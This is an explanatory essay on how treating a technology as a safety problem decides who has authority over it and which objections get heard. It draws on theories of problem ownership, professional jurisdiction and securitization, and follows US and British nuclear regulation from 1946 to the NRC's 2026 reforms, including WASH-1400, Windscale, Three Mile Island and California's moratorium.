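# How framing a technology as a safety problem changes who has authority over it

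## What a safety framing is and how it can move authority

A safety framing treats a technology mainly as a source of harm, which experts estimate and regulators try to keep below an acceptable level. Governments have applied this framing to nuclear power, genetic engineering, parts of the internet and, more recently, the most capable AI models. When officials frame a public question as "is it safe?", they influence the rules that follow, but they also give some professions and agencies the right to answer and exclude some objections from the discussion. Scholars have described this effect under several names since the 1980s, developing their concepts through studies of drunk driving, librarians, phrenology and war as well as technology.

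Suppose a company proposes a plant on the edge of a town of 5,000 people that would burn industrial waste and sell the electricity to a city a hundred miles away. The state holds a hearing on whether the plant is safe. It calls a toxicologist to explain what the smoke contains and at what dose it harms people, an engineer to explain how often the filters fail, and perhaps a doctor who has studied cancer near similar plants. A resident objects that the town will breathe the smoke while the city gets the power and shareholders elsewhere get the profit. Her neighbor adds that the valley has always lived from farming and wants to continue. Both may be right, but the chair can move on without answering them because neither point helps determine whether the plant is safe.

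Now suppose the state asks who should pay for the plant and who should own it. The hearing needs accountants, the city's electricity planners, the county tax assessor and people who own houses near the site. A cooperative might ask for a share of the revenue. The toxicologist has little to add. The hearing is now mainly about the first resident's complaint, which raises a distributive question about who gains, who pays, who owns and who bears the risk. Her neighbor raised a cultural question, about whether a technology fits the way of life, values or identity that people want to keep, and this hearing may not address it either.

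Framing a problem means choosing what kind of problem to treat it as. That choice determines which facts count as relevant and which remedies people will consider. A safety hearing, for example, could lead to a better filter but is unlikely to lead to cheaper electricity for the town. *The powers of problem definition* (Weiss, 1989), a study of government paperwork, makes a similar point. It describes a problem definition as a package that combines an account of the causes and consequences of something undesirable with a theory of how to improve it. Such a package can lay the groundwork for policymaking, form part of it, and result from it. Framing need not be deceptive, since any hearing needs an agenda and any agenda leaves something out.

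### Who owns a problem

A group "owns" a public problem when other people look to it to define the problem and say what to do about it. The idea comes from the sociologist Joseph Gusfield's 1981 book on drinking and driving, *The culture of public problems*. According to *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research*, a later review of the book, Gusfield found that research and policy centered on the "killer drunk". They blamed car accidents on the moral failings of individual motorists and paid less attention to social institutions and physical surroundings. A town without a late bus may have more of these deaths, but alcohol researchers and traffic police have no control over bus service.

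The introduction to *The Culture of Public Problems* also distinguishes causal responsibility (what brought a problem about) from political responsibility (who has to do something about it). For example, smoke from the plant may cause an illness while the state's environmental agency has the duty to act. The agency will then tend to describe the illness in terms of what it can regulate.

Gusfield argued that the accepted picture of drunk driving came from political and ethical choices and that objective conditions did not dictate it. This plausibly explains why the picture includes some facts and omits others, but the facts it includes can still all be true, as it is true that alcohol impairs drivers.

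Ownership of a problem can also shift from one group to another. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott described professions as competitors for jurisdiction, the recognized right to define and handle a problem, whether or not a statute grants it. According to a later review, also titled *The system of professions*, these contests start when social or technical change weakens a profession's control over its work or creates new areas of work, as computers did. One profession may take work from another, as psychotherapists did from the clergy, or the rivals may reach an agreement, as lawyers and accountants did.

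Abbott thought that an occupation needs abstract knowledge to compete at all. In a passage that *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes, he remarks that beauticians can get licenses and real estate agents can write a code of ethics, but only a profession with a system of abstractions can redefine its problems and "seize new problems". Risk analysis looks like knowledge of this kind. A method for estimating the probability and size of a harm depends little on what causes the harm, so a specialist can apply it to reactors, pesticides and software, while a resident's knowledge of her own valley applies only there. The review points out that Abbott's theory can show where professions will fight over a jurisdiction but does not predict who will win.

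Scientists can also use the line between science and everything else in these contests. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, called the way they draw this line boundary-work. They choose which characteristics to attribute to science so that it contrasts well with whatever they want to keep out, and their choice depends on the opponent. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when he argued against the authority of the church, but as abstract and pure when he argued against engineers, who had built the railroads without much help from physicists.

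One of Gieryn's cases was about who may judge evidence, which is also the issue in the town. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, the phrenologist George Combe claimed to read character from bumps on the skull. In 1818 he told his audiences to test the doctrine by observing nature for themselves. His critic William Hamilton, a philosopher, answered that an ignorant public could not see the finer points. The anatomists, who wanted judgment left to people with training, won. Edinburgh University refused Combe its chair of logic, and the city's School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists. Gieryn shows that the anatomists had careers and reputations to protect. But phrenology was also wrong, so finding that an exclusion served the people behind it does not settle whether it was a mistake.

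### Safety and security

"Safety" and "security" both mean protection from harm, and German uses one word for the two, but they lead to different politics. A safety framing concerns accidents and side effects. A security framing treats a technology mainly as a threat from adversaries, or to the state, and may justify exceptional or secret measures. At an industrial plant, a safety inspector asks how often the filters fail, while a security officer asks whether somebody could steal the waste or blow up the tanks. Publishing the filters' failure rate lets critics check the inspector's work, but publishing the guards' schedule would help a thief. The security officer therefore has a reason, which the inspector lacks, to close hearings to the public.

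In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde call an issue's move into this second category "securitization". A speaker with authority, typically a national leader or a state institution, first declares that something threatens the survival of a "referent object", which may be a state, a people or anything else the speaker presents as needing protection. An audience then has to accept the claim. If it does, the speaker can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow.

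In the town, the governor might announce that saboteurs could use the plant to poison the region's water. If the legislature agrees, the state can classify the plans, close the hearing and override the local zoning board. The resident who asks about profits is now worse off than under the safety framing, because she seems to be delaying the region's defense. Under the theory, the audience's acceptance of the threat makes the exceptional measure possible, whether or not the threat is real. Scholars of what became known as the Paris School later added that an issue can also become a security matter through routine administration and surveillance, without any dramatic announcement.

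Such attempts can meet resistance, including from scientists. In August 1982 the US Department of Defense, worried that the Soviet Union was exploiting American research, blocked about 150 unclassified papers out of the 626 due to be presented at an optical engineering meeting in San Diego. A National Academy of Sciences panel responded in September with a report that Gieryn reads as boundary-work. To argue for autonomy, the panel separated university research from its technological uses, blamed the leaks mostly on espionage, equipment sales and illegal trade, and recommended that the great majority of scientific communication stay free of controls. But when it hinted elsewhere in the report that federal funding was too low, it stressed the connection between research and technology, reminding legislators that the country's technological lead rested on basic science. The strategy may not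 have worked, since by February 1983 the Reagan administration was reviewing how to control unclassified papers with military uses.

### Assessment and management of risk

Regulators also had a boundary problem. During the 1970s US agencies developed procedures for estimating the cancer risk from chemicals. Their decisions on substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde were bitterly controversial, and scientists, companies and public-interest groups all attacked the procedures. Congress ordered a study, which became *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), published by the National Research Council, the operating arm of the US National Academies. Most of the study committee's fourteen members came from public health, toxicology and decision analysis. The committee also included a law professor, a political scientist, an employee of the chemical company American Cyanamid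 and a member of the autoworkers' union's health and safety department.

The committee divided regulation into two elements. Risk assessment uses the available facts to define the health effects of exposure to something hazardous. Risk management weighs the policy alternatives and selects one, combining the assessment with engineering data and with social, economic and political concerns. An assessment has up to four steps. For the plant, an assessor would first ask whether a chemical in the smoke can cause cancer (hazard identification), and then how the number of cancers rises with the dose (dose-response assessment). The assessor would next estimate how much smoke the townspeople would breathe (exposure assessment), and finally combine the dose-response and exposure results to estimate how many of them would fall ill and how uncertain that estimate is (risk characterization).

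*The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the definitions chapter of the National Academies' report, leaves it to management to judge whether a risk is acceptable and whether the cost of controlling it is reasonable. The resident's complaint about the profits would also belong to management. The committee recognized that such complaints mattered, and named the unequal distribution of the costs and benefits of regulation among the roots of the controversy. But its mandate did not extend to the broad questions of social policy that critics had raised, so it had little to offer on them.

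The committee also thought that assessment involved policy choices, including in the dose-response step. The largest animal study then on record used 24,000 animals, and its designers set out only to find the dose that raises tumors by 1 percent. Regulators often worried about risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. To estimate risks that small, an assessor has to extend a curve far below any tested dose, and the National Academies showed that several curves could fit the same animal data but diverge widely at low doses. An assessor might predict no extra cancers in the town using a curve with a threshold, but some using a curve without one. Biology helped rule out a few curves but did not single out one. The committee called choices like this "risk assessment policy" and wanted agencies to set them out openly in uniform guidelines.

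The National Research Council asked for a clear conceptual distinction between risk assessment and risk management but rejected proposals to move assessment into a separate organization. It argued that assessors and managers need to talk to each other and that relocating the assessors would not produce better data.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stated the distinction more sharply. Its 1986 guidelines, as the legal scholar Howard Latin quotes them, required assessors to work "independently from considerations of the consequences of regulatory action". In a description of staff roles, the EPA (2015) left it to managers to combine the science with "other non-scientific considerations specified in applicable statutes". This division of labor was supposed to let managers consider the resident's objection. But if the statute does not mention ownership, or who receives the electricity,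 the manager may have no more authority to consider it than the toxicologist had.

### Ten expected deaths

Risk analysts in many fields use a more compact definition than the committee's. They list the things that could go wrong, multiply the probability of each by the size of its consequences, and add up the results:

$$R = \sum_i p_i c_i$$

Here *p* is the probability of an outcome and *c* is its consequence, such as a number of deaths. The sum is the expected harm, meaning the average harm if the same situation occurred many times.

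Two hazards can have the same expected number of deaths, in this case ten. One could be a technology that everyone in a country of 50 million uses and benefits from, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 10,000 of them. The other could be the waste plant, if its smoke were certain to kill ten people in the town, which gets nothing in return.

| | National technology | Plant in the town |
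|---|---|---|
| Probability of the harm | 1 in 1,000 | certain |
| Deaths if it happens | 10,000 | 10 |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that nobody dies | 99.9% | 0% |
| Average risk to one exposed person | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 500 |
| Who gets the benefit | the people at risk | people elsewhere |

An average resident of the town bears 10,000 times the risk of an average citizen in the national case. The total leaves this out, along with whether the people at risk get any of the benefit and whether anyone asked them. It also leaves out a reason to worry more about the national case, which is that ten thousand deaths at once could overwhelm hospitals and destabilize a government. Someone can fear that more than ten separate deaths without having miscalculated.

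An analyst can repair some of this. The National Academies chapter tells assessors to determine which groups are exposed and which are especially susceptible, such as pregnant women and the very old. An assessment can therefore show how harm is distributed if the assessor reports it by group as well as in total. A government could also give extra weight to deaths among people who get no benefit, but someone would have to choose the weight, and toxicology cannot determine what it should be. The distribution of profit is harder still to include, since none of the four steps covers it.

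### Winner's objection and the reply

In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), the political theorist Langdon Winner advised critics of industry to think twice before discussing "risk" at all. For the second edition, he titled the chapter containing this advice "Risk Assessment: A Hazardous Pursuit".

His argument starts from ordinary usage. People call an open pit beside the path to a school a hazard, and they fill it in or fence it off. A risk is something people take, as an investor or a gambler does, in the hope of gain. So an opponent who agrees to discuss the "risk" of a plant has already accepted that she must judge it in light of some good it brings, and that she shares in that good. In the imagined town, she gets none of it.

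Winner argues that once the discussion has begun, scientists' demand for strong evidence becomes, in effect, a moral rule about harm and responsibility. He cites a study for the EPA of residents at Love Canal, an abandoned chemical dump in New York State. Its author wrote that the chemicals might be responsible for much of an apparent increase in chromosome damage, but urged prudence because the study lacked a contemporary control group. Such caution is good science, but it delays action when applied to policy. The discussion then turns to the cost of each remedy and to comparisons with the risks of lawn mowers and bathtubs. Winner does not think that most risk analysts intend to protect industry. He compares environmentalists who join the debate to a novice in a card game with a stacked deck, and adds that it is little comfort that nobody stacked it on purpose. He recommends using other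 words where they fit. Polluted air is pollution, and dangerous factory work may be a question of social justice. He accepts the language of risk for technologies whose effects are truly uncertain, such as recombinant DNA, which scientists had discussed in terms of possible laboratory accidents at the 1975 Asilomar conference.

One reply is that a shared measure lets weak parties win on evidence. A town that cannot outspend a company or outvote a city may still be able to show that a measured risk is too high. Winner's own account gives this reply some support. Upton Sinclair, a socialist, wrote dozens of books against capitalism, and the one that had the most effect was *The Jungle* (1906), which exposed unhealthy conditions in the Chicago stockyards. Readers could want safe meat whatever they thought of capitalism. But Sinclair told an alarming story about a visible hazard and did not calculate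 the risk, so his success supports arguing from safety more than it supports measuring risk.

The case for measurement is stronger where nobody can see the harm. Suppose the plant's ten deaths fall over twenty years, and about 1 in 100 residents dies each year of all causes. About 1,000 residents will die in that time, and chance alone could easily move the total by 30 in either direction, so ten more deaths would not stand out unless they all had a rare cause. Calling the smoke "pollution" would not reveal them, and the company could keep denying them. Animal tests and a model of exposure can predict these deaths before anyone falls ill. One reason to rely on such indirect evidence, according to the National Academies chapter, is that nobody wants to release a new substance and discover years later that it is a powerful carcinogen.

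Tests cost money, and the company can often spend more on experts than the town can. Even so, the reply seems right for a town whose complaint is about illness. It helps the resident who objected to the profits much less, because she could win every argument about the dose and still get only a better filter.

### Four questions and four rival explanations

To judge whether a safety framing has moved authority in a real case, we can examine who decides, whose knowledge counts as evidence, which objections the people in charge rule out, and where those objections go. The last question is easy to forget, but an objection has a much better chance if another forum with real power will hear it. The resident may get nowhere at the safety hearing and then win before the tax board. When the US Supreme Court confirmed federal control over nuclear safety in 1983, it left economic objections to new plants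 with the states.

Industry power or statute could also explain why ownership stayed off the agenda. The company might have kept it off whatever question the state had asked. If the legislature gave the agency authority only over emissions, its officials had no choice but to leave ownership out, although someone framed the problem for the legislature too. Framing is the better explanation where the companies and the law stay the same but the admissible objections change with the question.

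Secrecy and urgency have different observable effects. Secrecy excludes people who lack clearance, so it shuts out independent toxicologists as well as residents. Urgency gives officials a reason to postpone questions of cost and ownership. If urgency is the real reason for the delay, officials should return to those questions once the deadline has passed.

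## Nuclear power from 1946: federal safety, state economics

Civilian nuclear power in the United States grew out of a secret weapons program, and at first only people with security clearance could evaluate it. In 1946 Congress settled a dispute over whether the military or civilians should control atomic energy by creating a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The federal government kept a monopoly on nuclear technology and materials, so there were no licenses for people living near a nuclear site to challenge.

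The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and own reactors, and made the AEC responsible for encouraging the new industry, licensing it and protecting the public. Justice Byron White described the limits of the AEC's authority in his opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation* (1983). The AEC could consider national security, health and safety, but not whether a region needed the electricity or what customers should pay, which state utility commissions had long decided. During the 1954 debate, a congressman asked whether the AEC would have to find that the public needed a plant before licensing it. Representative Sterling Cole replied that existing authorities already regulated such matters, saying, "We do not touch that in any respect." If the imagined waste plant had been a reactor, the toxicologist would have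 testified before the AEC, while the resident who objected to the profits would have had to go to her state's utility commission.

Congress kept for itself the decision about who would pay for a nuclear catastrophe. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, most of it from the Treasury, and victims risked going uncompensated for losses above that. Congress set the cap before anyone had worked out how likely such an accident was.

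The AEC put promotion first. *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983) describes regulatory laws written largely by scientists, who assumed reactors were safe when little was known about reactors. In 1962 the AEC forecast that nuclear plants would make up half of the country's generating capacity by 2000. Doubts about its neutrality eventually undermined its legitimacy, and Congress abolished it in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and a separate energy research agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over most of the promotion. The split removed an obvious conflict of interest, but it also left the NRC with little reason to discuss anything except safety. By 1982 the NRC had repealed its rules on whether a utility could afford to build and run a reactor, explaining that it was concerned with a utility's finances only where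 they affected public health and safety.

### Event trees and fault trees

Until the 1970s, engineers mostly checked whether a plant could survive a fixed list of accidents, such as a break in its largest cooling pipe. The AEC also wanted to estimate the probability of accidents that had never happened, so it asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a study. The NRC published the result in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants.

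The method combines two kinds of diagram. The first, an event tree, traces what could follow a mishap. Suppose a large cooling pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation (an invented figure). The analyst asks whether the emergency cooling works and, if it fails, whether the containment building holds. Each answer adds a branch, and each path ends with a different release of radiation.

A fault tree runs backward from a failed system to the causes. Say that either of two pumps can cool the reactor, but both draw water through the same valve. Cooling then fails if both pumps fail or if the valve does. If each pump fails 1 time in 100, independently of the other, and the valve fails 1 time in 10,000, the probability that cooling fails is about

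$$p = (0.01 \times 0.01) + 0.0001 = 0.0002$$

If the containment then fails 1 time in 10, the worst path has a frequency of

$$f = 0.0001 \times 0.0002 \times 0.1 = 2 \times 10^{-9} \text{ per year}$$

which is once in 500 million years. The analyst does this for every path, uses weather and population data to estimate how many people each release would kill, and adds up the results.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the pumps fail independently. If a single fire always disables both, cooling fails about 1 time in 100 and the worst path becomes about fifty times as likely. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cable insulation and disabled several safety systems at once. Rasmussen's team knew that failures could be linked. When it lacked data on how closely, it sometimes took the geometric mean of the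 probabilities for independent and fully linked failures, which for these pumps would be 1 in 1,000, a figure nobody had measured.

The team examined one plant in Virginia and one in Pennsylvania and applied the results to a future industry of 100 reactors. It estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and predicted that most meltdowns would kill few people. The study became famous for the comparison in its executive summary, which put an American's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, against 1 in 2 million for lightning and 1 in 4,000 for car accidents. The summary also rated a reactor accident that killed a thousand people about as likely as a meteorite strike that killed the same number.

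These figures counted only deaths soon after an accident. In the worst accident the team calculated, about 3,300 people would die early and about 45,000 more would die of cancer over the following decades. Lightning causes no delayed cancers, so the comparison left out most of the deaths from reactor accidents but none of those from lightning.

The NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review Rasmussen's study. In September 1978 the group reported that the method was a real advance and that the NRC should use it more. But the group could not tell whether the meltdown estimate was too high or too low, and it was certain that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. It also criticized the statistics and said that the study was hard to follow and that the executive summary described its contents poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the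 summary.

Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American power reactors had run for fewer than a thousand reactor-years in total, so the study's estimate implied at most a 1 in 20 chance of such an accident by then. That is some evidence that the estimate was too low, but not proof. A small leak and operator errors caused the accident. The study had drawn attention to both kinds of failure, which older reviews had neglected. The NRC then relied more heavily on the study's method. Its 1986 safety goals set the acceptable risk of prompt death for people living near a plant at one-thousandth of their risk from all other accidents.

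Probabilistic risk assessment gave more authority to reliability engineers, who had developed fault trees for missiles, and to nuclear engineers, statisticians and specialists in radiation doses. Critics now needed their own model of a plant's pumps and valves, or the training to find mistakes in someone else's. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which included physicists, had that training and published a long attack on WASH-1400, which was possible because Rasmussen's team had written out its assumptions. A farmer who wanted no reactor in the valley, however unlikely an accident was, could not take part in this debate. The safety goals did not help him either, since the commissioners had chosen the one-thousandth themselves and no fault tree could show that it was the right fraction.

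### The Windscale Inquiry

Britain held a much broader discussion in 1977 but still reduced most of it to questions of fact. The state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels wanted to build a plant at Windscale, on the Cumbrian coast, to extract plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel, including fuel from abroad. The government appointed a High Court judge, Roger Parker, to hold a public inquiry, advised by a radiation expert and a chemical engineer. Parker heard evidence for 100 days.

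Parker allowed a wide range of objections. Friends of the Earth and other groups argued that the country did not need the plant, that it would help spread nuclear weapons, and that an economy running on plutonium would require armed guards and surveillance of workers and protesters. A royal commission had raised the last point the year before. Parker's 1978 report covered weapons, terrorism and civil liberties as well as radiation. He recommended that the plant go ahead without delay.

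Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science, analyzed the inquiry in *Rationality and Ritual* (1982). He argued that Parker treated the dispute like a trial, as a set of factual claims to test one at a time through cross-examination. Many objectors were really asking what kind of society Britain should build, and whether the public could trust the institutions that would run it for decades. To be heard, they had to restate this as a claim about radiation doses, electricity demand or the likelihood of theft. Parker could then reject each claim on the evidence, and whatever remained of the objection looked like emotion. Wynne called the inquiry a ritual because it demonstrated the state's rationality to the public without resolving the underlying disagreement.

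Wynne had taken part in the inquiry on the losing objectors' side, which may well have influenced his criticism of the judge's questions. Parker could also reply that he had not been appointed to decide what kind of society the country should have. Parliament could decide that, and in 1978 it debated his report and approved the plant. The broader question therefore did reach a body with the power to decide it, but in a weakened form, because the report had already declared most of the objections mistaken.

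Some of the factual disputes were worth having, too. The objectors doubted that there would be enough demand for the plant. This was a good argument in exactly the terms Parker preferred, but it did not persuade him. The plant opened in 1994 and closed in 2018, after foreign customers had largely stopped ordering.

### Fear at Three Mile Island

The American courts faced a similar problem after the accident at Three Mile Island on March 28, 1979. The plant had two reactors, and the undamaged one, Unit 1, was shut down for refueling at the time. The governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and many other residents left too. Very little radiation escaped, and a presidential commission found that the main health effect appeared to be on the mental health of local residents and plant workers. The NRC kept Unit 1 closed and announced a hearing on whether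 it could run safely.

A residents' group, People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), asked the NRC to study two further harms before deciding whether to allow Unit 1 to restart. PANE said the restart would severely distress people who already suffered from anxiety, rashes and aggravated ulcers. It said the restart would also damage the stability and cohesion of nearby communities, because residents had lost confidence in local institutions and outsiders now saw the area as a bad place to live. This second harm was partly economic and partly cultural. The NRC could have studied both harms and still approved the restart.

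The NRC's licensing board favored hearing evidence on distress. According to the D.C. Circuit's *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1982), the commissioners then split two to two, which excluded the evidence. Chairman John Ahearne thought the best way to reduce people's fears was to make sure the plant was safe. Joseph Hendrie thought Congress had already chosen nuclear power "even if it makes some people uneasy". Peter Bradford, who wanted to hear the evidence, pointed out that no other agency had authority to assess the stress of a restart and act on it. After a fifth commissioner joined in 1981, the commission voted three to two to keep the evidence out.

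PANE sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which required the NRC to protect public health and safety, and the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which required every federal agency to study the environmental effects of its major actions. One majority of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Atomic Energy Act did not require the NRC to consider psychological health. A different majority held that NEPA did, reasoning that psychological health is part of health.

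On April 19, 1983, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court in *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy*. Because nobody had appealed the first holding, the Court ruled only on environmental law and did not interpret the NRC's duty to keep the public safe.

Justice William Rehnquist accepted that NEPA can cover effects on psychological health, but he held that an agency has to study an effect only if it follows fairly closely from a change in the physical environment. Restarting Unit 1 would release a little radiation, send warm water into the Susquehanna River and add to the fog around Harrisburg. The NRC had studied all of these, as well as the risk of another accident. The residents' distress came from their perception of that risk, and Rehnquist reasoned that a risk is something that has not happened in the physical world. He therefore found the causal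 chain too long, and NEPA did not require the NRC to study the distress.

Rehnquist also argued that agencies would have to use their limited resources on "psychiatric expertise that is not otherwise relevant" to the work Congress had assigned them. They would struggle to tell people whom a risk had made ill from people who only disliked a policy, since both may feel anxious. He said NEPA did not give citizens a general opportunity to argue about policy, which they should do through the political process. The complaint about the community also failed, because the appeals court had made it depend on the complaint about health.

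The argument from expertise is partly circular. The NRC employed reactor engineers and no psychiatrists because Congress and the agency's predecessors had defined its task in terms of reactors and radiation. An agency can also hire specialists or commission a study. The American Psychological Association told the Court that its members could measure psychological effects, and several medical institutions were already studying stress around the plant.

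Two social scientists, Freudenburg and Jones, later tested the claim that nobody could separate illness from opposition. Edelstein (2004), in *Contaminated Communities*, reports that they found no support for it in the research literature. In their own data on a proposed nuclear plant in Washington State, opposition to the plant and perceived stress did not correlate. Data from one site cannot prove that the two are always separable, but the Court had less evidence than this. Edelstein also thinks the ruling had a chilling effect on other reviews. In 1984 the Department of Energy declined to consider perceived risk when choosing a site for nuclear waste, saying it could not compare such a "subjective condition" fairly between sites.

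Rehnquist's better argument was that if agencies had to consider fear of a reactor, they might have to consider other fears too. Neighbors had already tried to use NEPA against jails and low-income housing by citing the risk of crime. An agency would find it hard to explain why fear of a reactor counted but fear of poor tenants did not, so a rule that counted distress would not always help the weaker side.

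The Court sent the residents' objection to the political process, which they had already tried, but local voters had no power over the reactor. In May 1982, voters in three counties around the plant opposed reopening Unit 1 by a wide margin in a nonbinding referendum. The NRC approved the restart in 1985.

### California's moratorium

California had more power than PANE because as a state it could pass laws about electricity. Its dispute concerned used fuel, which stays dangerously radioactive for thousands of years. Utilities had expected to reprocess this fuel, so they had built only small storage pools. By 1983 about 8,000 metric tons had piled up, and the government had no permanent place to put it.

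In June 1976 Californians voted on Proposition 15, which among other things would have barred new nuclear plants until there was a permanent way to dispose of their waste. Its stated reason was the threat of harm to the land and people of California. The legislature had prepared a milder alternative that would take effect only if voters rejected the proposition, which they did. It barred the state from approving a new plant until the state energy commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated means of disposal. The legislative committee behind it described the waste problem as "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". If spent-fuel pools filled up, reactors might have to close, and customers would face unpredictable costs.

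Two utilities argued that federal law preempted, or displaced, the state moratorium. The U.S. Supreme Court decided their case on April 20, 1983, one day after *Metropolitan Edison*. White agreed that the federal government had occupied the whole field of nuclear safety, apart from a few powers that Congress had given the states, so a moratorium based on safety would be void. But Congress had left the states in charge of need, cost and land use. An NRC license meant that a plant was safe to build, not necessarily that it was a sensible investment.

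The moratorium's validity therefore depended on California's purpose, which White declined to examine closely. Legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, he wrote, so their motives are hard to establish. He added that an inquiry would be pointless, because a state that wanted to stop nuclear plants could refuse them one at a time on economic grounds. He accepted the "avowed economic purpose", and the moratorium survived.

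The two rulings differ in too many ways to serve as a clean test of framing. PANE wanted an agency to study a harm, while California wanted to refuse new plants, and the justices were interpreting different statutes. But psychological harm was a concern in both cases. Laurence Tribe, the law professor who argued California's case, had written in 1979 that the state wanted to spare its citizens the "psychic and economic costs" of managing waste with no assurance of safe disposal. In the Pennsylvania case, psychological harm was the only harm at issue, and the agency could ignore it. California was also concerned about the cost to electricity customers, and it could act on that without having to prove psychological harm.

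California also supplies a better test. Proposition 15 and the legislature's moratorium would have stopped new plants for much the same reason, the lack of a disposal method. The companies, the waste and the federal law were the same. Under White's reasoning, a moratorium based on the danger to Californians would have been void, while one based on uncertain costs was valid. The Atomic Energy Act had separated safety from economics, but the label the legislators chose determined which category their moratorium fell into.

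Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed with the result but rejected this distinction. He thought Congress had reserved to the NRC only the question of how to build and run a plant safely, and had left the state to decide whether to have one at all. The NRC judges a reactor's dangers without comparing them with the risks and costs of coal or any other source the state could use instead. If the state could not make that comparison either, the decision would fall to the utility that wanted to build. Blackmun would have upheld a ban even if the state had passed it out of fear of a meltdown.

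Blackmun's opinion would have let a state openly consider its residents' fears, while White's required the state to describe them as something else. Tarlock agreed with Blackmun. He saw no real distinction between the economics and the safety of nuclear waste, and called the Court's distinction a fiction. He warned that other states could use the ruling as a guide to drafting their own laws, but that later judges might not honor it. He also noted that the Court treated the NRC differently. In June 1983, in a third nuclear case, it let the agency assume in its environmental reviews that stored waste would never leak, so uncertainty that could stop a plant in California did not have to delay a federal license.

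In *Global Benefits Versus Local Concerns* (1995), Reilly argued the opposite. She thought Congress had meant to promote nuclear power nationwide and should preempt state regulation completely. California had set no cost above which nuclear power became too expensive, which suggested to her that the state's economic purpose was a pretext for its own views on safety. Local refusals also did harm elsewhere, since nuclear plants could replace fossil fuels and so reduce global warming. This argument is also distributive, because people far from a plant lose some of its benefits when its neighbors refuse it, yet have no say in state hearings.

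### Judging motives after 1983

Later courts changed the boundary between federal and state authority several times. *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), which the article *PG&E and Silkwood* pairs with the California case, arose from a worker's contamination with plutonium in Oklahoma. The Supreme Court allowed a state jury to award punitive damages for the contamination. People could therefore win compensation in state court for a radiation hazard that the state legislature could not have regulated directly. Reilly saw a contradiction between the two cases. She also describes a 1985 ruling in which a federal appeals court struck down a New Jersey township's ban on storing used fuel because it concluded that the ban's real purpose was to protect the public.

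Vermont tested Tarlock's warning. Its legislature had passed laws that required its own approval before the Vermont Yankee reactor could run past March 2012, and in 2010 the state senate voted against an extension. The owner, Entergy, sued. In *Entergy v. Shumlin* (2013), a federal appeals court found from the legislative record that concern about radiation had motivated the laws, although the statutes themselves gave permissible reasons. The record included committee meetings in which legislators and their advisers discussed how to avoid mentioning safety. The court held that federal law preempted the requirements.

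The state lost the argument about safety, but two weeks after the ruling, Entergy announced that it would close the reactor anyway because cheap natural gas had made it unprofitable.

In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Supreme Court returned to the question of state motives but did not agree on an answer. Virginia had banned uranium mining, and a company that wanted to mine a large deposit argued that the state's real concern was radiation from later processing and waste, which the NRC regulates. The Court upheld the ban 6–3. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for himself and two others, noted that the Atomic Energy Act does not cover mining on private land and objected to judges searching for hidden purposes. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two colleagues agreed with the result but saw no need to discuss motives so broadly. Chief Justice John Roberts, in dissent, thought a state should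 not be able to regulate nuclear safety indirectly by banning something else. A state can therefore ban uranium mining without defending its reasons, though it may still have to defend them if it refuses a reactor. The line between permitted and forbidden purposes also matters in other fields, including in the child-safety exception to recent US plans for preempting state AI laws.

Outside the courts, states kept real power over nuclear plants through economic regulation. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than twice the original estimate, and the state's utility commission decided how much of the cost customers would pay. In November 2025, after years of rising bills, Georgia voters replaced two of the commissioners.

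### New priorities at the NRC since 2024

Congress has recently asked the NRC to consider more than safety. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 told the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300 on May 23, 2025. The order criticized the NRC for guarding against remote risks without regard for the downsides of such caution, and told it to consider the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security. It set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. It also told the NRC to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. With that instruction, the president openly intervened in a choice between dose-response curves that data alone cannot settle.

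This partly restores the combination of promotion and regulation that Congress broke up in 1974. The safety standard remains in the statute, but the agency that applies it is now also instructed to help the industry grow. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as telling the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power.

Most of the changes that followed concern procedure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's final rule *Increased flexibility in the mandatory hearing process* (2026), which took effect in May, loosened the rules for hearings that the NRC must hold even when nobody objects. In July the NRC proposed a 553-page licensing overhaul (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026).

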